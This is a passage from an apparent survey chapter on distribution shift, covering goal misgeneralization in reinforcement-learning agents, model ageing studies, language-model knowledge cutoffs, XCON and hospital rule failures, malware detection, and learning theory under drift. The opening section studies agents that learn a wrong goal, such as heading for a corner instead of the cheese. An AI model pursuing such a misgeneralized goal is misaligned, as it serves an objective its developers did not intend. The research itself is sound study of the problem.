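An agent that ignored coins would still hit some by accident. The researchers therefore worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent hit the visible coin slightly more often than that, so the coin had some influence on it. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20 percent of the level learned to find them anywhere.

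Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The agent earns little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there is more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following a fixed routine without one. An agent that bumped into walls would meet the first condition but fail the second. The definition concerns behaviour only, so it doesn't settle whether the agent has anything like a desire.

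*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why training can tolerate the wrong goal. In its example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is somewhere else, and let reward run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most α in average reward. In practice, training stops short of the best possible average reward by some small margin ε. If α is no larger than ε, a mouse that always heads for the corner, wherever the cheese is, can count as fully trained.

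They propose letting an adversary choose the training mazes, looking for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. An agent that ignores the cheese will then keep meeting mazes in which the cheese has moved. They prove that an agent trained to within ε of the ideal under this scheme will also be within ε of the best achievable reward on any mix of the available mazes. Existing algorithms only approximate the scheme. In grid-world experiments, these algorithms did better than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. Developers must also be able to generate mazes that expose a wrong goal and reward the right behaviour in them, which is much harder outside a simulator.

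Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study what an agent pursues after training on more than one goal. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve had a single target, and the other 96 had one target followed by another. They then tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects, with one pair in each maze. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that the agent had not seen in training.

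Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to score every object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. After training on a second target, agents still favoured features of their first target, even where the second target lacked them. Their behaviour would therefore have been harder to predict from the latest stage of training alone. The agents were small networks in 8-by-8 mazes, and it is not known whether large language models, which are also trained in stages, carry over early goals in this way.

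### How models age

Vela and colleagues tried to measure how often models fail, using 32 datasets. These covered flight delays at 15 American airports, the share prices of 11 companies, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They tested four standard types of model on each dataset, for a total of 128 pairs of model and dataset: ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights), a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network.

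They simulated deployment 20,000 times. Each time, they picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the preceding year, and tested it on data that began dT days later. Their measure of ageing is the ratio of the later squared error to the initial one:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀).

A ratio of 1 means no change. At a ratio of 2, the squared error has doubled and the typical error has grown by about 41 percent. All the models were good to begin with, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variation in the outcome.

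Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91 percent of the 128 pairs, but they do not say how far the ratio had to rise, or for how long, before they counted a pair as degraded. In a separate analysis they treat a model as accurate while the ratio is below 2, but they do not apply that limit to the 91 percent. The figure therefore does not show how severe the typical decline was. It is also weaker evidence than 128 independent results would be, because 104 of the pairs involve airports or share prices. The same storms and airlines affect different airports, and the same stock market affects different companies.

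The paper also treats ageing as distinct from drift, partly because none of the datasets contained an abrupt change in the outcome. This distinction is hard to accept, because the expected error of a fixed model can't rise unless the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes, and that distribution can change slowly or in ways that don't show in a plot of the outcome. The method may also exaggerate the decline. The earliest test data came directly after the training data and sometimes overlapped with them slightly. Since neighbouring days tend to be alike, the initial error was probably lower than it would have been on a typical day.

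The paper has better evidence that the choice of model matters. On one dataset, ridge regression stayed accurate for several years, while the neural network worked well for a year and then failed. Errors on some of the patient and weather data hardly changed, even though the data had visible trends, outliers or seasonal swings. A shift in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

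The performance of language models fitted to a narrow task can also vary considerably over time. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* evaluates models trained on radiology reports from 2017 using reports from 2018 to 2022. The patients' ages, the frequency of fractures and the vocabulary of the reports had all changed. The models were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops if a model misses fractures or reports ones that aren't there. Over successive 90-day windows, the small Gemma-3-1B averaged 0.615, with a standard deviation of 0.100. A different training method raised the average to 0.750 and cut the deviation to 0.084. The larger Gemma-3-4B was steadier under either method, with averages of 0.871 and 0.893. Like the simulations by Vela and colleagues, this test used stored records, so nobody acted on the predictions.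 Flu Trends ran as a live service, and a change to the surrounding product may have caused much of its error.

### Language models after their training data end

Researchers now often measure how language models' performance declines on newer text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) recounts early work by Lazaridou and coworkers showing that a language model does worse the further a text lies beyond its training period. *TiC-LM* (2025) reports that a 2022 comparison of four domains found a marked decline over time for news, social media and science, but less for food reviews. The language people use to describe food has presumably changed less.

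In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace the decline in accuracy month by month, using 9,000 multiple-choice questions they wrote about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. Models had to answer from memory, and guessing among the four options would give a score of 25 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0 percent on facts from January 2025 and 27.2 percent on facts from February, the month that its developer, Anthropic, gives as the limit of its reliable knowledge. The stated date was a less accurate guide for other models. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 April for GPT-6 Astra, but both models' scores reached their lower level only on facts from June.

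Li and colleagues also asked models for the earnings per share of 50 American companies. Sol came close enough in 87 percent of cases for results published before its knowledge cutoff, and in 31 percent for later results. They then gave Sol information from before each quarter began and asked for a forecast. Its average error rose from 0.14 percent of the share price before the cutoff to 0.30 percent after it. The error of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model that served as a control, grew by slightly more, because the later quarters were harder to predict. Sol lacked memory of the later results, but the test found no sign that it had become worse at forecasting.

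A drop in a model's scores on problems from after its training cutoff can also mean that its scores on earlier problems were too high. If the training data included a problem and its solution, the model can repeat the solution without solving the problem. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro did better on Linux kernel crashes fixed before its January 2025 cutoff than on those fixed later. The advantage was 6.85 percent for resolving the crash and 22.73 percent for producing a patch almost identical to the programmers' own. The larger gap on the second measure suggests that the model was partly reproducing published fixes it had memorized.

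Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Test of Time*. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step problems from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models showed no decline on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average did 2.2 percentage points better. When models were instead asked to fill in missing words in abstracts from the same kind of paper, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points in the team's own set of papers and by 3.5 to 5.3 points in an earlier set. Rewriting problems from a programming benchmark also removed a decline that other researchers had reported. The 2.2-point improvement is less certain than its confidence interval implies, since all eight models answered the same questions, but there was clearly no general collapse in accuracy.

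The evidence is less clear for newer models. All nine models in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) did worse on puzzles posted after their training cutoffs than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. The drop ranged from 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 24 for Grok 4.7. But only 56 puzzles were recent enough to count, and only three of the nine drops were larger than twice their standard error. The recent puzzles may also have been harder.

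Models tend to do worse on questions whose answers have changed than on questions that require only skill. *Asking For An Old Friend* describes tests of eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed with new evidence. Performance fell sharply when a question called for the current answer, and the models often gave the old one because their training data contained far more of the older literature. This can happen even if the new evidence appeared before the training cutoff. *TiC-LM* cites a finding that models answer mostly with knowledge from years before their cutoff.

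## How rule-based systems fail, and in what sense the failure is the same

A medical expert system would also give an outdated answer if the evidence had changed and nobody had updated its rules.

### How a correct rule goes wrong

The mail administrator's rule marked a message as spam if it contained a link to an unfamiliar site and the sender was not in the recipient's address book. Even if the rule works well at first, it can go wrong later without anybody editing it.

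A rule can fail because its condition stops matching. Some companies install security software that replaces every link in incoming mail with a link to the company's own scanning service. A rule that looks for links to unfamiliar sites then never applies, because no message contains one. The spam is the same, but the records have changed, as they did when a software update made domestic card payments appear as foreign.

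The rule's conclusion can also become false, which is concept drift. Suppose the company hires an outside firm to send payslips, which arrive from an unknown sender with a link to an unfamiliar site. The condition matches as the administrator intended, but the right answer for these messages is now "legitimate".

Then spammers begin to send pictures of QR codes, with no link in the text. The spam filter has no rule about pictures, so it delivers them. It is receiving a kind of input that whoever wrote the rules did not consider, much as the card filter received payments from a country that no customer had visited before.

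Fixing one failure can also cause another. To get the payslips delivered, the administrator adds a rule that overrides the others and delivers any message with "payslip" in the subject line. The old rule's wording is unchanged, but it no longer stops the fake payslips it used to catch.

### Brittleness

A rule-based system can also fail when the world does not change. It may be brittle, meaning that its performance drops sharply at the edge of the domain its designers had in mind. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, attribute much of the success of such systems to their narrow focus, and note that the knowledge in them often includes no statement of its own limits. Their example is Mycin, a medical program whose rules link symptoms to diseases without modeling how a disease causes symptoms. Such a program has little to fall back on when a patient has an illness that its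 rules leave out.

A failure is due to brittleness rather than drift if the system would have failed on the same case on the day its authors finished it. For example, an early program for planning computer installations assumed that every customer had an indefinitely long room and laid out the cabinets in a straight line, so it could not work out the exact lengths of some of the cables. This was brittleness because the assumption about customers' rooms had never been true.

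Brittleness and distribution shift often occur together, because a shift can bring in more cases from the edge of the domain. Learned models are brittle too, as with the straight line fitted to low-speed braking tests.

### XCON, a rule base that never stood still

R1, later called XCON, was the program that assumed an endless room. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer manufacturer, let customers choose the parts of their machines, and employees called technical editors checked that each order was complete and would work. About a fifth of orders lacked a necessary part. DEC had tried and failed three times to automate the task before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on R1 in December 1978.

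*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes a version of the R1 program with 772 rules, 480 of which dealt with configuration itself, and a database of 420 components. One rule applies when the program is placing modules in a box, the next module is a multiplexer without any panel space, and the box has enough free slots. The program then checks for panel space. A typical order had about 90 components, and R1 applied rules an average of 1,056 times to configure an order.

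In late 1979, six experts checked R1's output for 50 orders and found 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. McDermott fixed the rules, and R1 then configured all 50 orders correctly. That result is weak evidence of how R1 would handle other orders, because he had used the same 50 to correct the rules.

R1 did much worse in regular use. According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders from May to December 1980. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the input, and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The first three groups were faults in R1's own rules or database, so these faults accounted for roughly three fifths of the reports, or about 24 percent of orders.

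McDermott attributes the problems to R1 having encountered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, which makes this mostly a case of brittleness. But by June 1980, the average order had also become significantly more complex than at the end of the 1979 tests. This is covariate shift, and it probably brought more orders close to the limits of R1's knowledge. It is impossible to tell from the problem reports how much each influence contributed.

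Adding rules one at a time had side effects. R1's programming language, OPS, checks all the rules at every step and selects among those that apply. If one rule uses all the data that another uses and more, OPS gives priority to the more specific rule. A programmer can therefore add an exception without changing the general rule, but a new rule can also displace an old one in cases that the new rule's author never considered.

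In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a newer version of OPS with only about 500 rules, having eliminated about 150 by removing redundancy, finding generalizations and simplifying the program's strategies. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to leave a rule base convoluted and hard to follow. By December, R1 had grown again to about 850 rules. Only about 100 of the additional rules supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. The others gave R1 new abilities, such as planning the floor layout of a real room.

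DEC then took over the program, a handover that Polit describes from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*. The new maintenance group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon, partly because none of its members knew the language. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warns that a system that isn't updated will quickly become obsolete. By the time of his article, XCON had 2,500 rules, and DEC was continually modifying it to handle new options.

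Not all of this growth was a response to change. Bobrow and colleagues, writing when XCON had about 3,500 rules, break down 2,500 of the additions. Slightly under 40 percent made major refinements to existing knowledge, and 10 percent made minor ones. About 35 percent dealt with new types of system, and 15 percent extended the task to matters such as laying out cables. Even the 35 percent overstates drift, because it includes rules for PDP-11 computers, which DEC was already selling when the project began.

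By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, as Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*. That is about 60 rules a week, or 1 percent of the total. Suppose that every change replaced a rule that had become wrong, and that an order used 100 different rules chosen at random. If DEC had then stopped maintaining XCON for a single week, the chance that an order involved at least one outdated rule would have been

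1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

The true figure must have been much lower, because DEC also changed rules to improve or extend the program, and some changes will have involved products that few customers ordered. Still, a program that applies hundreds of rules to each case is sensitive to even a small share of bad rules.

XCON nevertheless worked well. Bobrow and colleagues state that it configured over 97 percent of orders for VAX-11 computers, and Soloway and colleagues still call its performance satisfactory. The main burden of change was labour, and development had taken more than 50 person-years by 1986. The rule base was also becoming harder to alter. DEC therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor, XCON-in-RIME, with the aim that people could go on changing it.

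Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, cite a similar DEC estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year. They add that DEC divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize, because no single person could master all the products. Some of the telephone equipment that their own program configured for AT&T changed almost as fast. They stored their product knowledge in a language that automatically detects contradictions. This check can catch a new rule that conflicts with an old one, but it cannot detect when a consistent set of rules no longer matches the product.

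### Hospital alerts that stopped without a sound

At DEC, the people who maintained the rules worked for the company that changed the products, and factory staff checked the results. Hospitals use many smaller rules, often with less checking. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four failures in software that reminded doctors about tests and treatments at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

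One rule concerned amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. The software suggested a thyroid test for patients who had been taking the drug for at least a year and had not been tested within the past year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them, but it never appeared for patients who started later.

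The fault was hard to notice. The alert applied only after a year of treatment, so the fault had no effect for the first year. The number of alerts then declined slowly as old patients came off the drug and new ones took their place. The fault was discovered by chance in February 2013, when one of the researchers demonstrated the alert to others and it failed to appear. The hospital corrected it the next day.

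The table compares this failure with the other three. The researchers estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by fitting a linear model to the normal periods, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. One patient can trigger the same alert several times, so the number of patients affected was smaller than the number of alerts.

| Alert | What happened | Estimated effect | Duration |
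|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 missing | November 2009 to February 2013 |
| Lead test for 2-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 176,708 missing | 850 days |
| All reminders | A software upgrade altered the code that processed them | 859,182 extra | A few days |
| Antiplatelet drugs for patients with coronary artery disease | A drug-classification service failed after a reboot | 69,592 extra | 19 days |

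The failures that removed alerts lasted for years, and nobody complained about the missing alerts. Those that added alerts ended within days or weeks. Doctors complained almost at once when the software recommended mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy.

The amiodarone rule is the only pure example of a correct rule whose condition stopped matching. The lead alert failed because somebody edited it, and the upgrade introduced an ordinary programming error. The antiplatelet rule is closer to the amiodarone case. It recommended a drug such as aspirin if the patient was not already taking one, and the faulty service classified no drugs as antiplatelets. In both cases the software stopped recognizing a drug. The amiodarone alert therefore disappeared, since it required the drug to be present, while the antiplatelet alert appeared for everybody with the disease, even those already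 taking such a drug.

The change of code also fits the formal definition of distribution shift. Before November 2009, no patient without code 40 needed a thyroid test because of amiodarone. After that, some did, so the correct output for the same recorded input had changed. A learned model trained on records from 2008 would have failed in much the same way, since it could not have learned anything about code 7099.

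Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 American hospital executives responsible for medical information systems. All but two had experienced at least one such malfunction, and 18 named changes to codes or data fields as a cause. The survey shows that the problem was not limited to one hospital, but not how common it is nationally, because the respondents were volunteers from a mailing list. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018) likewise found that updates to code sets were a recurring problem across organizations and record systems.

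*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine further cases involving the way a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that wrongly included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the whole body, as with some eye drops. Such a list may have been wrong from the beginning, in which case the failure isn't drift.

### The argument for a shared failure

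The hospital's rule and a model fitted to its records would have failed for the same underlying reason. The argument has three premises.

1. Evidence from an earlier time determines the system's decision function, whether people turned the evidence into rules or an algorithm fitted a model to it.
2. The error that users experience depends on this function and on the distribution of cases they have now.
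3. Nothing in the function changes when the distribution does.

The system's error can therefore rise even though its code runs correctly and its rules or weights are as its developers left them.

In symbols, let P₀ be the joint distribution when the developers finished the system and P_t the distribution at a later time t. The change in expected error is

R_t(f) − R₀(f) = Σ [P_t(x,y) − P₀(x,y)] · L(y, f(x)).

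As before, it doesn't matter where f came from. Since L is either 0 or 1, the rise in error is at most half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. In the invented inbox, where spammers largely stopped sending links, 200 messages in 1,000 moved from one entry in the table to another, so the error could rise by at most 20 percentage points. It rose by exactly that much, from 15 to 35 percent. A shift can also lower the error, as in the card example where the police broke up several gangs.

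The accuracy of both rule-based systems and learned models depends partly on something outside them. This similarity does not imply that they decline at the same rate or make the same mistakes.

### Three objections

Some rules seem immune to drift because they state something that cannot change, such as the laws of arithmetic. Others are correct by definition. If a bank's policy is to review every transfer above €10,000, a rule that selects those transfers can't be wrong while the policy is in force.

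This is partly true. Bobrow and colleagues mention Dendral, an early program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements. Its developers could build the knowledge needed to interpret those measurements directly into procedures because that knowledge was fairly static. Rules about molecules last much longer than rules about a manufacturer's current products. But a rule also has to match the cases it is meant for. The medical fact behind the amiodarone alert remained true throughout the three years the alert was failing. Similarly, a bank's rule for flagging large transfers will give wrong results if a software update starts recording amounts in cents or splitting each transfer into several entries. Policies and laws can also change, as in the tax example.

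Another objection is that "distribution" is only a metaphor when applied to rules. McDermott built R1 by reading manuals and questioning experts, not by fitting it to a random sample of orders. His rules were also supposed to hold in every case they covered, whereas a learned model is supposed to be right only on average.

Unlike a learned system, a rule-based system has no well-defined training distribution. In XCON's case, nobody can measure how far today's orders have moved from the experience of the experts McDermott consulted. This difference does not refute the argument that both kinds of system fail in the same sense, because defining expected error requires only a function, a set of present cases and the correct answers to them. A rule-based system has all three, which is why DEC could report that XCON configured 97 percent of orders.

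Rules can also handle cases their authors have not seen. R1's database described each component by about eight properties, such as the number of slots it needed. If DEC introduced a new module that followed the existing constraints, a clerk could in principle enter its properties and the old rules would place it correctly. A learned model may also generalize this way, but its developers usually have to test whether it does.

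The last objection is that the third premise is out of date because learned models can be refitted automatically. A program can collect new examples every night and produce a new model by morning, while somebody has to edit a rule base.

Automatic refitting gives learned models an advantage where correct outputs are cheap to collect and arrive quickly. But it only replaces one function with another that stays fixed until the next refit. Rule-based systems can have an updating process too. DEC used a problem form and a team of maintainers, which kept XCON useful for years. In many settings, the two kinds of system differ mainly in how much updating costs and how long it takes.

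Refitting also repeats the designers' earlier choices. Suppose a hospital had replaced its amiodarone rule with a model that used code 40 as an input but not code 7099. Refitting could not have enabled the model to identify which new patients were taking the drug. Even with both codes as inputs, the outcome would have depended on the labels. If the hospital had used doctors' own orders for thyroid tests as labels, and doctors had come to rely on the alert, they would have ordered fewer tests for the patients it missed. The refitted model could then have learned that patients with the new code did not need the test.

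### Noticing the failure, finding the cause and repairing it

Whether anybody notices a failure depends partly on what the system does when it has no good answer. A rule that does not match usually produces no output, which in a reminder system looks the same as "no action needed". In Wright and colleagues' survey, 24 of the 29 executives said that user reports had revealed malfunctions, while only 9 mentioned testing. Failures were easier to notice at DEC because every order needed a configuration and technicians had to assemble the machine, so they would find a missing cable or an impossible layout.

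A learned classifier normally returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data, though that answer may be wrong. A rule-based system can be easier to supervise if its designers make it report when no rule applies. For example, the mail filter that silently delivered pictures of QR codes could have held them for the administrator.

Finding the cause is usually easier when people can read the rules. Once the researchers knew that the amiodarone alert had failed, they could see that the rule contained code 40, and the correction took a day. But a readable rule helps less when the fault is outside the rule. The teams responsible for the antiplatelet alert needed weeks to trace the problem to the outside service, because the rule itself was correct. The investigators had to restore old backup tapes to explain why the lead alert had failed, because the manual record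 of edits was incomplete and the automatic one did not work properly.

In a learned model, the influence of one drug may be spread over thousands of weights, none of which is simply wrong. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) mentions CADE, a tool that helps by picking out samples unlike the earlier data and identifying how they differ. It can direct an engineer to the changed inputs, but not to a line that needs correcting.

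A small rule base is easy to repair. Changing "code 40" to "code 40 or code 7099" affects only patients with the new code. Refitting a learned model, by contrast, can change its answers for patients who have never taken amiodarone. In a large rule base, this advantage shrinks because the rules interact. Wright and colleagues suspect that the person who disabled the lead alert had meant to edit another rule. The hospital would have tested that other rule, but it had no procedure for checking that the rest still worked.

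In 1980, McDermott found that he could add whole new abilities to his program at DEC with virtually no change to the existing rules. By 1987, the number of rules had grown about sevenfold, and Soloway and colleagues described the program as increasingly difficult to change.

### Malware, where both methods face the same adversary

Security companies use both hand-written lists of signatures and learned classifiers to detect malware, which makes it a good case for comparing the two. In its simplest form, a signature identifies a known malicious file, for example by a sequence of bytes that occurs in it. The scanner checks each new file against the list and blocks it if any signature matches.

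Each signature is close to an invariant, because a file that stole passwords in 2016 would still be malicious today. The list as a whole can nevertheless become useless. In an invented example, it covers 90 percent of the malware in circulation at the start, and each month new programs that are not on it replace a fifth of that malware. After t months without an update, the share it still covers is

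0.9 × 0.8^t,

which is 46 percent after three months and 6 percent after a year. Every entry is as true as it was on the first day. The authors of malware can speed up the decline by changing a few bytes in an old program, so that the signature no longer matches.

A learned classifier uses features that many malicious programs share, such as the permissions an app requests or the functions it calls, so it can recognize malware that nobody has listed. But these features change over time in both harmless and malicious apps. *DRMD* (2025) notes that developers of legitimate apps keep adding functionality while malware developers imitate legitimate apps. A classifier can therefore fail by missing new malware or by blocking harmless apps that have changed, whereas a signature list mostly fails by missing malware.

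TESSERACT, a 2019 evaluation by Pendlebury and coworkers, showed that early tests had overstated how well Android malware classifiers performed. Some researchers had trained classifiers on apps newer than the ones they tested on, or had used an unrealistic proportion of malware. More recent tests usually order the apps by date.

The declines in these newer tests can be large. *Moirae* (2026) compares several detectors trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016. The accuracy of one, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46 percent on apps from 2017 to 61.50 percent on those from 2021. The F1 score of another, DroidEvolver, fell from 91.71 to 60.23 percent. The paper uses these detectors as baselines for its own system, Moirae, so an independent test would be more convincing.

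Moirae runs each app and examines its behaviour, without training on labelled examples of malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 percent over the five years. The comparison with the older detectors may be somewhat unfair, because Moirae was released in 2026 and its underlying AI models could have learned about malware from 2021 during training, while the older detectors had no information from after 2016. Moirae also missed about 23 percent of the malware from 2021, because some malicious programs do nothing suspicious until particular conditions occur.

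*Better Call Graphs* (2025) also finds that classification gets worse as the gap between training and test data grows, but part of the decline may come from a change in the mix of apps rather than from new kinds of malware. Harmless apps made up 84.9 percent of the test set from the first half of the period and only 32.7 percent from the second half. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence of a deeper change, using a benchmark that describes each app in several ways. The descriptions agreed less with one another over time, so the change was not confined to one type of feature.

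These tests concern learned classifiers, so they do not show how quickly a signature list would have declined on the same apps, but repair is easier to compare. An analyst can add a signature with little effect on the others, whereas a classifier needs labelled examples and a new round of training and testing. Both repairs depend on somebody identifying the new malware first, so automatic refitting is of little use if the labels do not arrive. *DRMD* cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, and that an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand. Both estimates date from before 2020, and automated analysis may have raised the number a company can review. *CITADEL* (2025) still describes continued labelling of Android malware as impractical at its present scale.

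### What hybrids inherit

A hybrid of rules and learning can go out of date in either part. If hand-written rules prepare the inputs, an obsolete drug code will give the learned model false information. Hand-written rules that take their facts from a learned model may produce a wrong conclusion when a classification that used to be right no longer is. The antiplatelet alert failed in a similar way without a learned component, because its rule was correct but depended on a separate service that had failed. Wright and colleagues warn that the possible points of failure multiply as such systems become more modular.

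Refitting one part can also hide a fault in the other. Suppose an algorithm weights hospital rules by how useful they have been. If the antiplatelet rule began to fire for every heart patient, the algorithm would reduce that rule's weight. There would be fewer false alerts, but a sound medical rule would lose influence, and the service that caused the problem would still be broken.

One advantage of a hybrid is that people can read its rules and compare them over time. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) compares rules this way to detect change in malware families. According to the paper, the most common detection methods, which monitor the error rate, are of limited use for malware because the correct labels typically arrive after a significant delay.

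## The trade-off between old data and current data

Even a learner that receives the correct output right after each prediction, and can refit itself without limits on time or computation, must select how many past examples to use. Recent examples reflect the current distribution but are few, while older ones are plentiful but may be out of date. As long as the distribution keeps changing, this choice limits the accuracy of any learning method.

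### Two sources of error

Suppose a learner trains on a window of the r most recent examples and picks the function that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Its excess error is its current error rate minus that of the best function in its family. Like earlier work, *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) traces this excess error to two sources.

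Statistical error arises because the window is small. A function's share of mistakes on r examples differs by chance from its true error rate, and the typical difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, as it did for the spam filter's test score. A learner that compares many functions is at greater risk of choosing one that did well by luck. The VC dimension, v, measures how flexible the family of functions is, and so how large this risk can be. It is the largest number of inputs to which the functions can give every possible combination of answers. The rules "flag payments above some limit" have a VC dimension of 1, because no limit flags the smaller of two payments and passes the larger. Linear classifiers with nine input features have a VC dimension of 10. The statistical error is of order √(v/r).

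Drift error arises because the window includes older examples. Let D be the most that any function's error rate can change from one example to the next. In a window of r examples, the oldest is r − 1 steps old, so an error rate may have changed by up to (r − 1)D since then. The average change over the window is at most half of that, but researchers usually use the simpler upper bound rD.

With all constants set to 1, the limit on the excess error is

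E(r) = √(v/r) + rD.

The table applies this to a linear classifier with nine inputs, when error rates can change by at most 0.01 percentage points per example (v = 10, D = 0.0001).

| Window r | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Since the true constants depend on the problem, these figures show how the errors trade off rather than what a real classifier would score. Setting the derivative of E(r) to zero gives the best window:

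r = (v / 4D²)^(1/3), with E = 3 · (vD/4)^(1/3).

The best window is therefore of order (v/D²)^(1/3), and the remaining error is of order (vD)^(1/3). If the drift is eight times faster, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length, about 157 examples, and the error doubles from 0.19 to 0.38. The exact length has only a small effect on the error. At the original drift rate, windows of 315 and 1,260 examples, half and twice the best length, both give an error of about 0.21.

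D is a rate per example, not per day, so a bank that collects eight times as many labels a day from the same changing stream of payments cuts D to an eighth and halves its error. This works only if the extra labels add new information, which labels for 500 near-identical spam messages do not.

### Why a better method does not remove the limit

*The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1998) proved that a learner can achieve an excess error of order (vD)^(1/3). This bound is tight because *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) had already proved that no learner can guarantee an excess error of ε unless the drift per example is at most of order ε³/v.

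An invented case shows where the cube root comes from. For a long time, exactly half of a bank's foreign payments have been fraudulent. Then the fraud rate starts to move by 0.01 percentage points with each foreign payment, and the bank doesn't know in which direction. After 300 foreign payments, the rate is either 53 or 47 percent. The bank should flag foreign payments if the rate is 53 percent and pass them if it is 47 percent, and the wrong choice leads to six extra mistakes per 100 payments.

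Payments from before the change don't help, because they look the same whether the fraud rate rose or fell. The last 300 payments contain about 155 frauds on average if the rate rose and 145 if it fell, but the count has a standard deviation of about 9. Even if the bank gives the latest payments the most weight, which is the best use of the data, it will choose wrongly about 27 percent of the time.

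More generally, r examples are enough to detect a difference in rates of about 1/√r. Over those examples, the rate moves by rD. The bank cannot reliably tell which way the rate is moving until rD reaches about 1/√r, which happens when r is of order D^(−2/3). By then the rate has moved by about D^(1/3), and it may change direction again. The 300 payments don't contain enough evidence to show the direction reliably, however they are processed.

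The error has no such floor when the distribution is fixed. Mazzetto (2024) points out in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* that every extra example is then useful, and the error goes to zero as the number of examples grows.

The limit describes the worst case. For every learner, some pattern of drift within the allowed rate causes an error of this size, but the error on a real stream may be smaller. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a stream in which the right answers in two tiny regions keep flipping. The distribution changes by D at every step but never moves further than D from its present state, so a learner can safely use all its past data. They also cite methods that do better when drift keeps to one direction or when changes are infrequent. In all these cases, the learner benefits from a regularity in the change, which somebody has to know about or detect.

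The theorem also assumes that examples are independent and D is small. A single abrupt change makes D large and the formula useless. There is still a choice about how much old data to use, but if the time of the change were known, the learner should train only on data from after it, even if there was little.

Label noise makes a considerable difference. The bank's problem was hard because the fraud rate was close to 50 percent, so each payment gave little information about the right rule. If one function in the family always gives the correct answer, a single mistake rules out a candidate for as long as that answer holds. According to *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015), the statistical error is then of order v/r, apart from a logarithmic factor. With v = 10 and D = 0.0001, the best window is about 316 examples and the sum is 0.06 instead of 0.19. But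 Helmbold and Long (1994) proved in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* that, for linear classifiers, even a learner with unlimited computing power can't keep its error below ε if the drift exceeds a constant times ε²/v.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, study an intermediate case, where the chance of a wrong label stays below a fixed limit of less than one half. In principle, the excess error then grows only with √D, as it does without noise, but the method that achieves this can take exponential time. For linear classifiers whose inputs all lie some distance from the boundary, they give a fast algorithm with an error that grows with D^(1/3). They also argue that no fast algorithm can improve on that rate, assuming an unproven conjecture about computational hardness. At D = 0.0001, √D is 0.01 and D^(1/3)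 is 0.046, so limited computing time can increase the error more than fourfold.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift rate

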